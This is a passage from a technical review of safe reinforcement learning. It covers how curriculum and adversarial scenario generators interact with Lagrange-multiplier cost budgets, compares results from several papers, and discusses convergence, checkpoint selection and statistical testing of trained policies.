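| On a safe path round it | 5 | 0.7 | 0 |

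If ζ is 0.6, both goals qualify and CURROT picks the one in the hazard field because it is closer to φ. The agent then has to enter the hazards or give up on the goal. CURROT did move its goals through the hazards in the experiment.

SCG also requires the agent's expected cost to be at most D̃ in every scenario of the new distribution. With D̃ at 1, the goal in the hazard field no longer meets this requirement, so SCG picks the one on the safe path. In the experiment, SCG moved most of its goals up a hazard-free corridor on the right side of the maze.

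### How SCG moves towards the target

An untrained agent may not meet either condition in any scenario, so SCG works in three phases. In the first, it looks for safe scenarios. After each batch, it adds a scenario to a buffer if the agent's cost there was no higher than the buffer's median. It then searches for new scenarios around those in the buffer, searching more widely around the higher-cost ones. This phase ends when the median cost falls to D̃.

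SCG next searches for scenarios with high returns in the same way, until the median return reaches ζ. In the last phase, it applies both conditions together and moves the distribution towards φ. The priorities can change gradually. In the most complex environment, SCG shifted a quarter of the weight from low cost to high return over the first ten iterations.

The threshold D̃ is separate from the budget d. Koprulu and colleagues set d to 0 in every experiment, but set D̃ to 0.25 in the safety-maze and 1 in the other environments. SCG therefore limits budget violations but can still supply scenarios in which the agent is slightly over budget.

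### Results in three environments

All the generators in the comparison trained the same constrained learner, PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. Besides the safety-maze, Koprulu and colleagues used safety-goal, in which a car has to reach a goal, and safety-push, in which the agent has to push a box to one. They ran ten seeds in the safety-maze and five in each of the others. Four related generators show which conditions mattered:

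| Generator | Condition on new scenarios | Where it produced the best final policies |
|---|---|---|
| SCG | Return at least ζ and cost at most D̃ | All three environments |
| CURROT | Return at least ζ | Safety-maze |
| CURROT with penalised reward | Return minus cost at least ζ | Safety-maze, but not in every run |
| CURROT with cost only | Cost at most D̃ | None |

"Best" here means zero cost and the highest success rate on the target tasks, judged by the median run. The other baselines were training directly on φ and four established curriculum methods, including prioritised level replay. None met this standard in any environment.

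It makes sense that the cost-only version fails if the agent can stand still. Standing still incurs zero cost in almost any scenario, so a generator that checks only cost will keep moving towards φ while the agent learns nothing. Requiring a minimum return prevents this.

SCG also had the lowest constraint violation regret among the methods that met the standard. Easier training scenarios lower this regret by construction, but Koprulu and colleagues also calculated it under φ. In the safety-maze, SCG's regret under φ was the last to level off, so its policies remained unsafe on the target tasks for longer than the other methods' policies. These violations would matter only if someone deployed the agent before training finished.

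Further tests in safety-push show that the conditions and the pace both matter. Without the safety phase, several runs ended with unsafe policies. Without either of the first two phases, SCG had the highest regret of all its variants and learned most slowly. Changing priorities over 5 or 20 iterations instead of 10 lowered the success rate and made the results more variable. Halving D̃ to 0.5 reduced regret in some runs, but several others finished with a nonzero cost on the target tasks. A stricter generator was therefore not always safer, although with only five seeds per setting, chance could easily have affected these results.

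### A multiplier that can only rise

Koprulu and colleagues do not plot λ, but they set the budget d to zero, so the error is never negative and the standard update can raise λ but never lower it. By the end of training, λ equals its starting value plus the gain times the total measured cost.

With a budget of zero, the training regret is also a sum of costs, so a generator that produces less regret should leave λ lower, roughly in proportion. The proportion is only rough because the reported regret uses discounted costs and the software may rescale the updates. Still, SCG probably ended with a lower multiplier than CURROT in the safety-maze, where CURROT's regret was high.

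A lower multiplier does not seem to explain the success rates, though. CURROT also reached 100% success at zero cost in the safety-maze, so its higher λ did not make the agent too cautious to succeed. Agents trained directly on φ had the lowest regret there but often failed, perhaps because they found the goal too rarely to learn how to reach it.

The researchers also trained agents on φ in safety-push with other constrained algorithms, including CPO, which has no persistent multiplier. These agents had high regret too, and several runs failed. Much of SCG's advantage probably comes from easier early tasks, whether or not those tasks stabilize the multiplier.

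### Attacks that a driver could survive

SCG looks for scenarios that the agent can already handle, so it is not an adversary. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, keep the adversary but try to make its attacks useful for learning. They are concerned about generators that maximise collisions, including their own earlier LLM-attacker. If a crash is unavoidable, the car gets a large penalty whatever it does, so it can't learn from the penalty which action was better. They argue that such scenarios make the policy's driving overly conservative.

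Mei and colleagues identified unsolvable scenarios using a rule-based expert driver that is given every other car's future path. A scenario counts as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of the route. They then used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, to make the generator produce solvable attacks more often.

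This reduced the number of unsolvable scenarios from 606 to 20 and raised the solvable share from 96.05% to 99.87%. The attacks stayed about as dangerous, with an average minimum time to collision of 0.577 seconds, compared with 0.582 before.

Even if only 4% of scenarios are unsolvable, they could disrupt a multiplier when the budget is tight. If the budget is 0.05 crashes per episode and every scenario is equally likely, unavoidable crashes would use 0.04 of that 0.05. After the fine-tuning, they would use about 0.001. The share of unsolvable scenarios could be higher in actual training, because the algorithm picks the attacks most likely to hit the car.

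The expert is an imperfect test of feasibility. Because it knows the future, it can avoid an attack that no driver could have foreseen. It can also fail in a scenario that a better driver would survive.

### How the choice of attacks moves the cost

The training system in *From Attacks to Curricula* predicts the current policy's probability of success in each scenario and draws scenarios in proportion to the probability of failure. Mei and colleagues call this learnability-guided training, but unlike the q(1 − q) score described earlier, the rule gives the most weight to scenarios that the car always fails.

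If f is the failure probability in each scenario, the failure rate in training becomes

mean of f + (variance of f) / (mean of f).

Suppose three scenarios have failure probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Uniform sampling gives a failure rate of 50%, while sampling in proportion to failure probability gives 71% for the same policy. The gap can widen as the policy improves. A car that always passes 95% of the scenarios and always fails the other 5% would train only on the ones it fails, so its measured failure rate would be 100%, compared with 5% under uniform sampling.

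The experiments didn't use a Lagrange multiplier. The cars learned with TD3, a standard off-policy algorithm, and a reward with fixed penalties for collisions and leaving the road. Unlike a multiplier, a fixed penalty doesn't accumulate error. If a designer added a multiplier λ and counted failures as cost, λ would rise as the sampler concentrated on the remaining failures. The designer could correct for this by reweighting the costs using the sampler's known probability of choosing each scenario.

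Mei and colleagues report up to 40.6% fewer training steps than the baselines, with fewer collisions and more completed routes in both normal and adversarial traffic. This supports matching attacks to the policy's current ability. But the learner had no cost budget, so the result does not show that the same rule would keep a constrained learner within budget.

### Raising the difficulty in stages

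Two benchmark studies tested slower curricula on learners that did have a multiplier. In *HASARD*, Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier on three difficulty levels in turn, for 100 million steps each. They compared it with 300 million steps on the hardest level alone. In one task, Remedy Rush, the agent collects health items and avoids poison. In the other, Collateral Damage, it fires rockets at moving targets without hitting neutral bystanders. The last row of this table adds their main benchmark result for the same method on the hardest level:

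| Training | Steps | Remedy Rush: reward | Cost | Collateral Damage: reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest level only | 300 million | 6.65 | 3.89 | 11.46 | 5.29 |
| Three levels in turn | 300 million | 18.82 | 4.90 | 15.32 | 5.22 |
| Hardest level only | 500 million | 13.51 | 5.14 | 14.51 | 4.97 |

The curriculum nearly tripled the reward in Remedy Rush and raised it by a third in Collateral Damage. Tomilin and colleagues attribute these gains partly to agents being less overcautious, and the higher cost in Remedy Rush is consistent with that. Longer training on the hardest level closed most of the gap in Collateral Damage but only about half of it in Remedy Rush. Much of the benefit may therefore be faster learning rather than a better final policy.

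Maps of the agent's movements in Remedy Rush show that, even on a fixed level, the agent first took risks, then hardly moved, and only later learned a strategy that was both safe and rewarding. A faster curriculum could go wrong by responding to the cautious stage as if it were a lasting weakness.

In *CRAX*, Tomilin and colleagues divided training equally between three levels and compared several constrained methods on the hardest one. The effects depended on the task:

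| Task | Effect of the curriculum |
|---|---|
| Point Goal | No improvement |
| Reacher Reach | Improved every method except PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier |
| Walker Pathway | Improved performance |
| Humanoid Height | Improved performance |

The researchers do not explain the exception in Reacher Reach, where a robotic arm reaches for a target among hazards. The PID learner may have had less room to improve, because it earned a reward of 42.7 with direct training, compared with 18.5 for the standard multiplier, although FOCOPS, a method that limits how far each update moves the policy, earned 125.4 with direct training and still benefited from the curriculum.

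A PID controller's gains could also stop suiting the task when the level changes. The results don't include λ, so they can't be used to test this explanation. Tomilin and colleagues also don't specify whether λ carries over between levels or resets.

Direct training left much of the budget unused in Walker Pathway, where a two-legged robot has to step around hazards. On the hardest level, agents averaged a cost of 14.8 with a standard multiplier and 10.4 with a PID-controlled one, against a budget of 25. Costs this low should lower the multiplier λ, so a high λ is unlikely to be the only cause of the agents' caution.

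### Moving the budget instead of the scenarios

Since λ responds only to the gap between cost and budget, a designer can also pace the budget. Suppose the severity has to rise by 20 while the final budget stays at 25. With η = 1, K_I = 0.01 and no damping, the linear model gives these results over the first 63 iterations:

| Strategy | Peak cost | Peak λ | Total cost above 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the severity at once | 45 | 3.0 | 240 |
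| Raise the severity steadily over 63 iterations | 28 | 1.6 | 64 |
| Raise the severity and the budget at once, then lower the budget steadily over 63 iterations | 45 | 1.6 | 630 |

Pacing the budget steadies λ just as well as pacing the scenarios, but it produces almost ten times as much excess cost. In return, the agent trains on the hardest scenarios from the start. That may be worthwhile in a simulator, where violations harm nobody, but it is a poor choice for a physical robot.

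Both ramps last one natural cycle of the multiplier, so the system settles as they end. If severity rises over 31 iterations instead, the cost drops 13 below the budget afterwards.

Tomilin and colleagues tested an extreme budget schedule in *CRAX*, although they describe it as transfer learning. They trained agents with no constraint for half of the steps, then switched to a constrained method with a budget of 25. This helped in Walker Pathway, where the agents used more of their budget than agents trained with the constraint from the start. It did not help in Point Goal or Humanoid Height. In Reacher Reach, every method except FOCOPS exceeded the budget after the switch.

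A gradual schedule should be less disruptive. The ADRC method uses one in the form of a moving reference, and Koprulu and colleagues mention a bidding system that relaxes its cost constraints during training. No experiment has combined such a schedule with an adversarial curriculum.

Making an intermediate budget too strict is also risky. In separate *CRAX* runs with budgets of 15, 25 and 35, Tomilin and colleagues found that tightening the budget by 10 reduced the agents' reward considerably more than loosening it by 10 increased it.

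### Limiting the change per iteration

Under the standard update, an adversary can make the swings grow by timing its reversals well, even if the speed at which it changes the scenarios is limited. In the linear model, the PID gains used earlier (K_P = 0.2, K_I = 0.01) keep the cost within about 7.4r of the budget, whatever the timing, as long as the severity never changes by more than r per iteration. To keep the cost within 5 of the budget, r must be no more than 0.68. If the maximum cost per episode is 100, the generator can guarantee this by replacing no more than 0.68% of its scenarios per iteration. A complete replacement then takes about 150 iterations.

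These numbers are inferred from a model without noise, and no experiment has tested them. SCG limits its steps through ε, but Koprulu and colleagues chose ε by a search and do not report how the results depended on it. Unlike a limit on the share of scenarios replaced, a limit on distance keeps the average cost stable only if small changes to a scenario cause small changes in its cost. Moving a goal slightly can put it inside a hazard and greatly increase the cost.

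Limiting the predicted change in cost would be more direct. Before releasing new scenarios, the generator could estimate their cost under the current policy and hold some back if the average would rise too much. This seems feasible, since a simple version of the success predictor in *From Attacks to Curricula* estimated a policy's average success rate to within about 2 percentage points. That error would still be large compared with a budget of 0.05 crashes per episode.

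Any such limit slows the search for failures. If each iteration may change only 0.68% of the scenarios, those that expose a serious weakness found in iteration 100 might not make up a tenth of the training distribution until about iteration 115. An agent that trains for only a few hundred iterations may never get enough practice on the last weaknesses found.

### Holding the generator still

Another option is to change many scenarios at once and then wait for λ to settle. After a jump of 20 in severity, the PID model takes about 41 iterations to bring the cost within 1 of the budget and keep it there. The standard update takes about 300, even with the damping from the curved reward. Windup can make the wait much longer.

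The curricula above differ widely in how long they keep the scenarios fixed:

| Study | When the scenarios change | Multiplier? |
|---|---|---|
| Koprulu and colleagues | After every policy update, 150 to 500 times in all | Yes |
| Mei and colleagues | Sampling weights every 25,000 steps, with new attacks in between | No |
| *HASARD* | Twice, 100 million steps apart | Yes |
| *CRAX* | Twice, about 167 million steps apart | Yes |

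SCG's success shows that a generator doesn't always have to wait, at least if it adds only scenarios the agent can already handle. The two benchmarks show that long pauses can work, but neither includes a comparison of different pause lengths. Mei and colleagues fixed their sampling weights between updates to save computation, not to stabilise the learner. The system kept generating attacks between updates, and the share of episodes with a new attack rose from zero to 90% over the first half of training. So the rule that the generator should wait until λ settles is also an inference.

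A fixed waiting time is hard to choose because the settling time changes with the task. The generator could instead wait until λ and the average cost both stop drifting. It should also require a minimum return, as SCG does, because a frozen agent can also have a steady cost and λ. If the current scenarios are infeasible, λ may never settle, so the designer would need a time limit after which the generator goes back to easier ones.

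Waiting longer between changes reduces how many weaknesses the generator can address. In 3,000 iterations, it can make about 73 changes if it waits 41 iterations after each, but only 10 if it waits 300. The agent may also adapt too closely to each set of scenarios and forget the previous ones, so each new set should include some older scenarios.

### Filtering out infeasible scenarios

The case for filtering is stronger, because researchers have tested its two premises separately. Roy and colleagues showed that an impossible constraint drives λ up, and Mei and colleagues showed that a generator can learn to avoid almost all unsolvable attacks without making the rest less dangerous. Together, these results suggest but don't show that filtering an adversarial curriculum would keep λ from rising.

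The choice of filter determines which failures the agent never practises. A filter based on an expert driver rejects scenarios the expert cannot solve, even if they occur in the target distribution. SCG's cost condition rejects more, because it excludes any scenario in which the current agent's expected cost is too high, even if a better policy could handle it. If applied to an adversary's scenarios, this condition would remove the failures the adversary is meant to find.

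SCG may have missed some failures. Koprulu and colleagues tested the final policies goal by goal and found good results everywhere except at some goals just above the hazard field in safety-goal. They did not test whether a more aggressive generator would have fixed these failures. A compromise would be to favour states near the edge of the policy's known safe region, as Prashant and Easwaran's generator does.

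A designer could also separate the search for failures from training on them. A fast adversary would attack a frozen copy of the policy, and the costs of those episodes would not affect λ. Attacks that passed the feasibility filter would go into a queue, and the generator would release them at a limited rate. This requires extra simulation, and some attacks would be out of date by the time the agent trained on them. The designer would still have a list of known failures that the agent had not yet trained on, including any that the filter had rejected.

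## Does a budget met during training still hold after training ends?

When training stops, the designer freezes the policy and usually discards λ. Episodes then come from the target distribution φ instead of the generator's last distribution p_k. A cost of 25 at the end of training describes the policy only under p_k. The cost in deployment also depends on how much φ differs from p_k, when training stopped, and how the designer chose which version of the policy to keep.

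### One policy, two mixtures

Suppose that, at the end of training, 60% of scenarios are adversarial with a cost of 40 and the rest are ordinary with a cost of 2.5. The training cost is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 25, which meets the budget exactly. If only 1% of scenarios are adversarial after training, the expected cost falls to about 2.9. The policy then leaves almost nine tenths of its budget unused, because it gave up reward in ordinary scenarios to offset the cost of attacks it will rarely meet. λ may have been exactly right for p_k, even though the result looks like caution lock-in.

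Training cost can also underestimate the cost after training. Suppose the budget is 10, one class of scenario has a cost of 60, and all others have a cost of 5. If the generator has reduced that class to 2% of training, the training cost is 6.1, so λ is falling or already at zero. If the class makes up 30% of the scenarios in use, the expected cost is 21.5, more than twice the budget. During training, a cost that high would have raised λ at the next update, but a frozen policy is no longer updated.

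Both examples assume that each class has the same cost in use as in training. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested a harder case in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated people with diabetes. They trained each agent on one patient, then tested it on others whose metabolism differed in ways the agent could not observe. Safe control meant keeping blood glucose in the healthy range more than 80% of the time, with a clinical risk index below 5.

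On average, seven of the eight algorithms met both requirements on the training patients but neither on the new ones. For PPO with a standard multiplier, time in range fell from 85% to 75% and the risk index rose from 4.1 to 6.2. The eighth algorithm had already failed on the training patients. Training on one patient is an extreme case, and a varied curriculum should prepare an agent better. The experiment also used clinical measures, so its results don't show how far the agents exceeded a cost budget.

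### Stopping in the middle of a cycle

Even if φ and p_k are identical, the final policy can be unrepresentative of the policies produced during training. In the frictionless model, the cost cycles between 15 and 35 around a budget of 25. A policy saved at a random iteration has a one-half chance of being over budget and a one-third chance of being more than 5 over.

The multiplier λ is a poor guide to when to stop training. Because λ lags a quarter of a cycle behind the cost, a designer who waits for it to reach its long-run average will save either the riskiest policy of the cycle or the most cautious one. If the designer stops as the cost crosses 25, λ is at 0 or 2, but its value no longer matters because the frozen policy doesn't use it.

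In *ReLOAD*, Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated two-legged walker to walk while keeping its height below a limit. Learning looked stable when averaged over several runs, but within a single run the agent alternated between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground. The finished agent's behaviour depended on which phase it was in when training stopped.

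Many convergence guarantees do not rule this out, because they cover a mixture of all the policies from training. To deploy the mixture, the designer has to store every policy and draw one at random. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, point out that the constraint then holds only on average over the draw, so the chosen policy may violate it badly. In the frictionless model, the mixture's cost is exactly 25, but the cost of a single drawn policy can be 35. Moskovitz and colleagues note that averaging the parameters of the stored policies instead is ineffective for deep neural networks.

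An adversarial curriculum weakens the guarantee further. The training average includes each policy's cost only on the scenarios from its own iteration. In deployment, the mixture's cost is the average of J_C(π_k, φ) over all the stored policies π_k, where φ denotes the deployment scenarios, and this average is not measured during training.

### Guarantees for the final policy

Researchers call the final policy the last iterate, and several have changed the updates so that it converges. *ReLOAD* uses optimistic gradients, which replace the current gradient g_k with 2g_k − g_(k−1). This assumes that the gradient will change by the same amount again in the next step.

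Applied to the multiplier, optimism turns out to be a form of PI control. Adding up the updates gives

λ = K_I × (sum of all errors) + K_I × (latest error),

so the proportional gain K_P equals K_I. Moskovitz and colleagues prove that making only one of the two updates optimistic is not enough to guarantee convergence, and the linear model illustrates why. With η = 1, K_I = 0.01 and both updates using values from the previous iteration, each ordinary cycle is 37% larger than the last. If only the multiplier is optimistic, the cycles stay almost exactly the same size. If both are, each cycle is about 73% as large as the one before. A PID controller can damp the cycle without changing the policy update because the designer can set K_P far above K_I, at 0.2 against 0.01 in the earlier example.

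Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) object in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that the algorithm for which *ReLOAD* proves convergence is hypothetical, since no one can compute its updates efficiently. Their own method rewards the policy for varying its actions and pulls λ towards zero, as Ding and Lavaei's dual regularisation does. They prove that the last policy approaches the best one within budget, even with several constraints. However, the proof allows very slow convergence, because the number of iterations can grow with the tenth power of the precision. Halving the error can therefore take about 1,000 times as many iterations.

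They also show that when the agent has to learn how its environment works, constraint violation regret over K episodes grows no faster than about K^0.93. The share of episodes that exceed the budget by more than a given amount must therefore shrink towards zero, but based on this bound alone, halving that share could take more than 16,000 times as many episodes.

The method did much better in simulation than its bounds suggest. Müller and colleagues generated a small random CMDP with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, and made the reward conflict with the constraint. The standard primal-dual algorithm kept oscillating and violating the constraint, while the new algorithm's oscillations died away. Raising the standard algorithm's learning rate made the oscillations faster but no smaller. The linear model gives the same result when one learning rate controls both updates,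 because the size of the oscillations depends only on the ratio of η to K_I.

Lu and colleagues improve the theoretical convergence rate with a similar combination of varied actions and a pull on λ. Halving the error takes about 32 times as much work with their basic method, and about 11 times as much if training starts with an accurate policy for the first value of λ. The factor falls to 4 if the algorithm nearly solves the policy problem before every update to λ, but each update then takes more work.

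All these results assume a fixed CMDP. Like the earlier convergence results, they apply only if the designer freezes the generator and finishes training under φ.

### Choosing which checkpoint to keep

Spoor and colleagues suggest saving checkpoints throughout training and picking one of them, instead of relying on the last policy. If the scenarios change, training costs are a poor basis for the choice, because picking the lowest cost would favour checkpoints saved while the generator was supplying easy scenarios. Running every checkpoint on the same scenarios from φ removes this problem.

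Testing the checkpoints does not remove selection bias. Suppose the budget is 25 and the designer tests 20 checkpoints on 13 episodes each, with a standard error of about 11 as in the earlier example. Even if every checkpoint has a true cost of 30, each has about a one-in-three chance of appearing to meet the budget. If the errors are independent, at least one will almost certainly pass. The checkpoints that pass will have an average measured cost of about 18, well below the budget.

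Picking the checkpoint with the highest return among those that pass can make this worse. Riskier policies often earn higher returns, so the rule favours an unsafe policy that passed the test by chance over a safe one.

The remedy is to measure the chosen checkpoint again on episodes that weren't used for training or selection. If it fails, testing other checkpoints until one passes would bring the bias back, so each further attempt needs new episodes and a stricter threshold.

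### Wrong assumptions about hidden conditions

A curriculum can also bias the agent's assumptions about things it cannot see. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) calls this curriculum-induced covariate shift. Its example is a car that cannot see black ice. If the generator keeps choosing icy roads because they are hard, the car learns that ice is common and drives slowly even in fair weather.

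They demonstrate the problem with a task in which an agent walks through several rooms and then eats either an apple or a banana. Only one fruit is correct in each level, and the agent can't tell which. A correct apple earns 3 and a correct banana earns 10. In the target distribution, the apple is correct 70% of the time, so always choosing it earns 2.1 on average and always choosing the banana earns 3. If a generator raised the apple's share to 90%, the averages would be 2.7 for the apple and 1 for the banana. An agent that learned to choose the apple would then earn only 2.1 on average in the target distribution.

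In the experiment, a regret-based level replay method kept changing the apple's share, and the best choice changed with it. Jiang and colleagues fixed this by letting the generator choose the rooms but drawing the correct fruit from the target distribution. The disadvantage of this method, which they call naive grounding, is that the generator can no longer give the agent extra practice on rare hidden conditions.

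The paper's main method, SAMPLR, keeps that ability. In the driving task, the generator chooses an icy track and the car drives on it. At each step, a second simulator copies the car's physical state but redraws the ice according to how likely it is under φ, given what the car has experienced so far. It then applies the car's action, and the agent learns from that outcome. The agent therefore visits the situations that icy tracks lead to, but learns how likely ice really is in each.

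These are the average returns over ten training runs, on Formula 1 tracks that the agents had not seen:

| Training method | Target distribution (about 6% ice) | 20% ice | 40% ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 581 | 332 | 95 |
| Level replay | 543 | 323 | 43 |
| Level replay with naive grounding | 618 | 363 | 75 |
| SAMPLR | 616 | 393 | 195 |

SAMPLR did as well as naive grounding on the target distribution and much better on very icy tracks. Uncorrected level replay did worst everywhere. It trained the agent on less ice than domain randomisation did, probably because ice-free tracks allow higher returns and therefore higher regret. This bias is the opposite of the overcautious driver's in the example, so a designer cannot assume that a generator that selects for difficulty will make the agent too cautious.

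The method needs a known distribution for the hidden conditions and a simulator that can reset to any state. The generator must also be able to produce every condition that φ contains. Two years later, Beukman and colleagues studied hidden information with their T-shaped mazes, but they focused on a generator that gets stuck on such levels. Neither paper includes a cost budget.

SAMPLR corrects the outcome of each situation, but the generator still determines how often each situation comes up. If a budget were added and the algorithm updated λ from the average cost of those episodes, λ would still change with p_k. The designer would therefore also need to reweight the episodes or use a reference set drawn from φ.

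A shift in the curriculum can cause problems even when the agent can see which scenario it is in. Jiang and colleagues show that such a shift leaves the best policy unchanged if the agent can identify the scenario exactly and the generator covers all scenarios, but their result applies to an agent that maximises only reward. With a shared budget, every scenario has the same λ, so more frequent attacks also increase the penalty on cost in ordinary driving. In the first mixture example, the car could recognise every attack immediately and still be too cautious in ordinary traffic.

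### Keeping a multiplier after training

A designer could also keep applying λ after training. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called A-Lag. The policy is a transformer that learned to imitate a teacher exploring unfamiliar tasks. Its weights stay fixed in use, but it adapts by taking its recent history as input. A second output predicts the immediate cost of each action. A-Lag multiplies each action's probability by exp(−λ × predicted cost), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

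The multiplier starts at zero and changes after every episode:

λ ← λ + η (episode cost − budget) / B_max

Here η is a step size, B_max is the largest budget in the training range, and λ stays between 0 and a cap. In the grid-world task, η and the cap are both 1 and B_max is 15. An agent that incurs a cost of 12 on a budget of 6 therefore raises λ from 0 to 0.4. At that value, if one action's predicted cost is one unit higher than another's on the network's scale, its odds relative to the other fall by a third.

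This set-up avoids one cause of oscillation, because behaviour changes as soon as λ does, without further policy training. Suppose each unit of λ lowers the episode cost by m, and λ rises by K for each unit of cost over the budget. Each update then multiplies the gap between cost and budget by 1 − Km. The cost overshoots the budget only if Km is above 1, and the swings grow only if Km is above 2. In practice, each update relies on a single noisy episode, and the agent's growing history also changes its behaviour.

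The test tasks differed from the training tasks. In the grid world and the two navigation tasks, PointGoal and CarGoal, goals and hazards moved from the centre towards the edges. In the two running tasks, HalfCheetah and Ant, the hidden speed limits were new. The table compares the same trained networks with λ held at zero and with λ adapting, averaged over three training runs. Excess cost is the amount over budget, averaged over all episodes:

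| Task | Episodes over budget: λ = 0 | Adaptive λ | Excess cost: λ = 0 | Adaptive λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 20.9% | 18.0% | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| PointGoal | 13.9% | 13.7% | 4.24 | 3.88 |
| CarGoal | 20.1% | 16.4% | 5.72 | 3.99 |
| HalfCheetah | 18.2% | 15.8% | 2.20 | 1.99 |
| Ant | 21.0% | 18.4% | 1.56 | 2.23 |

The adaptive multiplier slightly reduced the share of episodes over budget in every task, but 14% to 18% of episodes still exceeded the budget. Those episodes do not necessarily break the constraint, which limits the expected cost. In Ant, fewer episodes went over budget, but those that did exceeded it by about 12 on average instead of 7, so the excess cost went up.

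A fixed multiplier chosen on the training tasks sometimes did almost as well as an adaptive one. In the grid world, the average cost was 3.47 with a fixed λ and 3.45 with an adaptive λ. Kwon and colleagues also note that the cost predictor looks only one step ahead, so it can't steer the agent away from an action that leads to a hazard later. The first episode has no protection because λ starts at zero. The method also has to measure cost after training, so if the cost is a crash, λ rises only after the car has crashed.

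A shield added after training can act before harm occurs. The diabetes study by Kwon and colleagues tested one that predicts a patient's glucose for each candidate action and makes dangerous actions less likely. For PPO with a standard multiplier, this shield raised time in range on unseen patients by 8 percentage points in type 1 diabetes and 14 in type 2 with an insulin pump. A simpler shield with fixed rules often made control worse. It started an oscillation of its own by correcting high glucose so strongly that glucose fell too low, then recommending food, which pushed glucose up again.

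With the remaining-budget method of Sootla and colleagues, one policy can learn to handle a range of budgets if the starting budget varies randomly during training. A designer who finds that the frozen policy overspends under φ could then also give it a smaller starting budget without retraining.

### Testing the finished policy

Whatever the designer deploys, the rules for testing it should be set before anyone sees the results. They should specify the target distribution φ, how to choose a checkpoint, the number of episodes and the standard for passing. Koprulu and colleagues did part of this when they scored their final policies on the target tasks instead of the curriculum.

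The number of episodes depends on how much the cost varies. For a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus h, the usual formula is

n = (1.96 × standard deviation / h)².

With a standard deviation of 40, an interval of ±2 requires about 1,540 episodes. The 128 episodes used in the *CRAX* benchmark would give about ±7. Halving the interval takes four times as many episodes.

A policy trained to exactly its budget will usually fail a strict test. With 1,540 episodes and a budget of 25, the measured average must be below about 23.3 for the designer to be 95% confident that the true cost is within budget. A policy with a true cost of 25 would pass only 5% of the time, however many episodes were used. If the designer instead trains to a budget of 22 and the policy reaches that budget under φ, the policy will pass about 90% of the time.

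The formula fails when rare episodes account for most of the cost. In the robotic arm task described earlier, a mug that falls halfway through an episode adds 22,500 to the cost. Suppose this happens once in 1,000 episodes and the cost is otherwise 5. The true average is 27.5, over a budget of 25. Yet a test of 1,540 episodes has a 21% chance of containing no falls, and the measured average would then be 5 with almost no variation. The true standard deviation is about 711, so an interval of ±2 would need about 486,000 episodes.

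Testing each class of scenario separately can reduce that number. Suppose all the falls come from one awkward layout that makes up 1% of φ, and the mug falls in 10% of episodes with that layout. If the designer runs 1,540 episodes on that layout alone and weights the result by 1%, the uncertainty in the average cost from falls drops from about ±36 to ±3.4. A scenario generator can find such layouts, but their weights must still come from φ. This approach does not help with hazards that the generator has not produced and the designer has not thought of.

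Separate costs for each class also help when the designer is unsure about φ. In the second mixture example, the costs were 60 for one class and 5 for the rest, so the average cost is 5 + 55s, where s is the share of the class with cost 60. The policy meets its budget of 10 as long as s is at most about 9%. A designer can more easily judge whether s will stay within that limit than whether one assumed mixture is exactly right.

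The average can be within budget even when some episodes go far over it, so the results should include upper quantiles of episode cost, such as the 95th and 99th percentiles. They should also include the share of episodes over budget and the average excess, since these moved in opposite directions in Ant. Repeating episodes on the same few scenarios does not make up for a small sample of scenarios. If 1,500 episodes come from only 50 scenarios, the result can still depend heavily on which 50 the designer drew.

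A precise test of one policy is weak evidence about the training method that produced it. Another run with a different random seed may stop at a different point in the cycle or meet a different sequence of scenarios. The designer should therefore train several policies and report each one's result separately. Even five passes out of five would not rule out an unreliable method, since one that fails 45% of the time would produce that result about once in twenty attempts.
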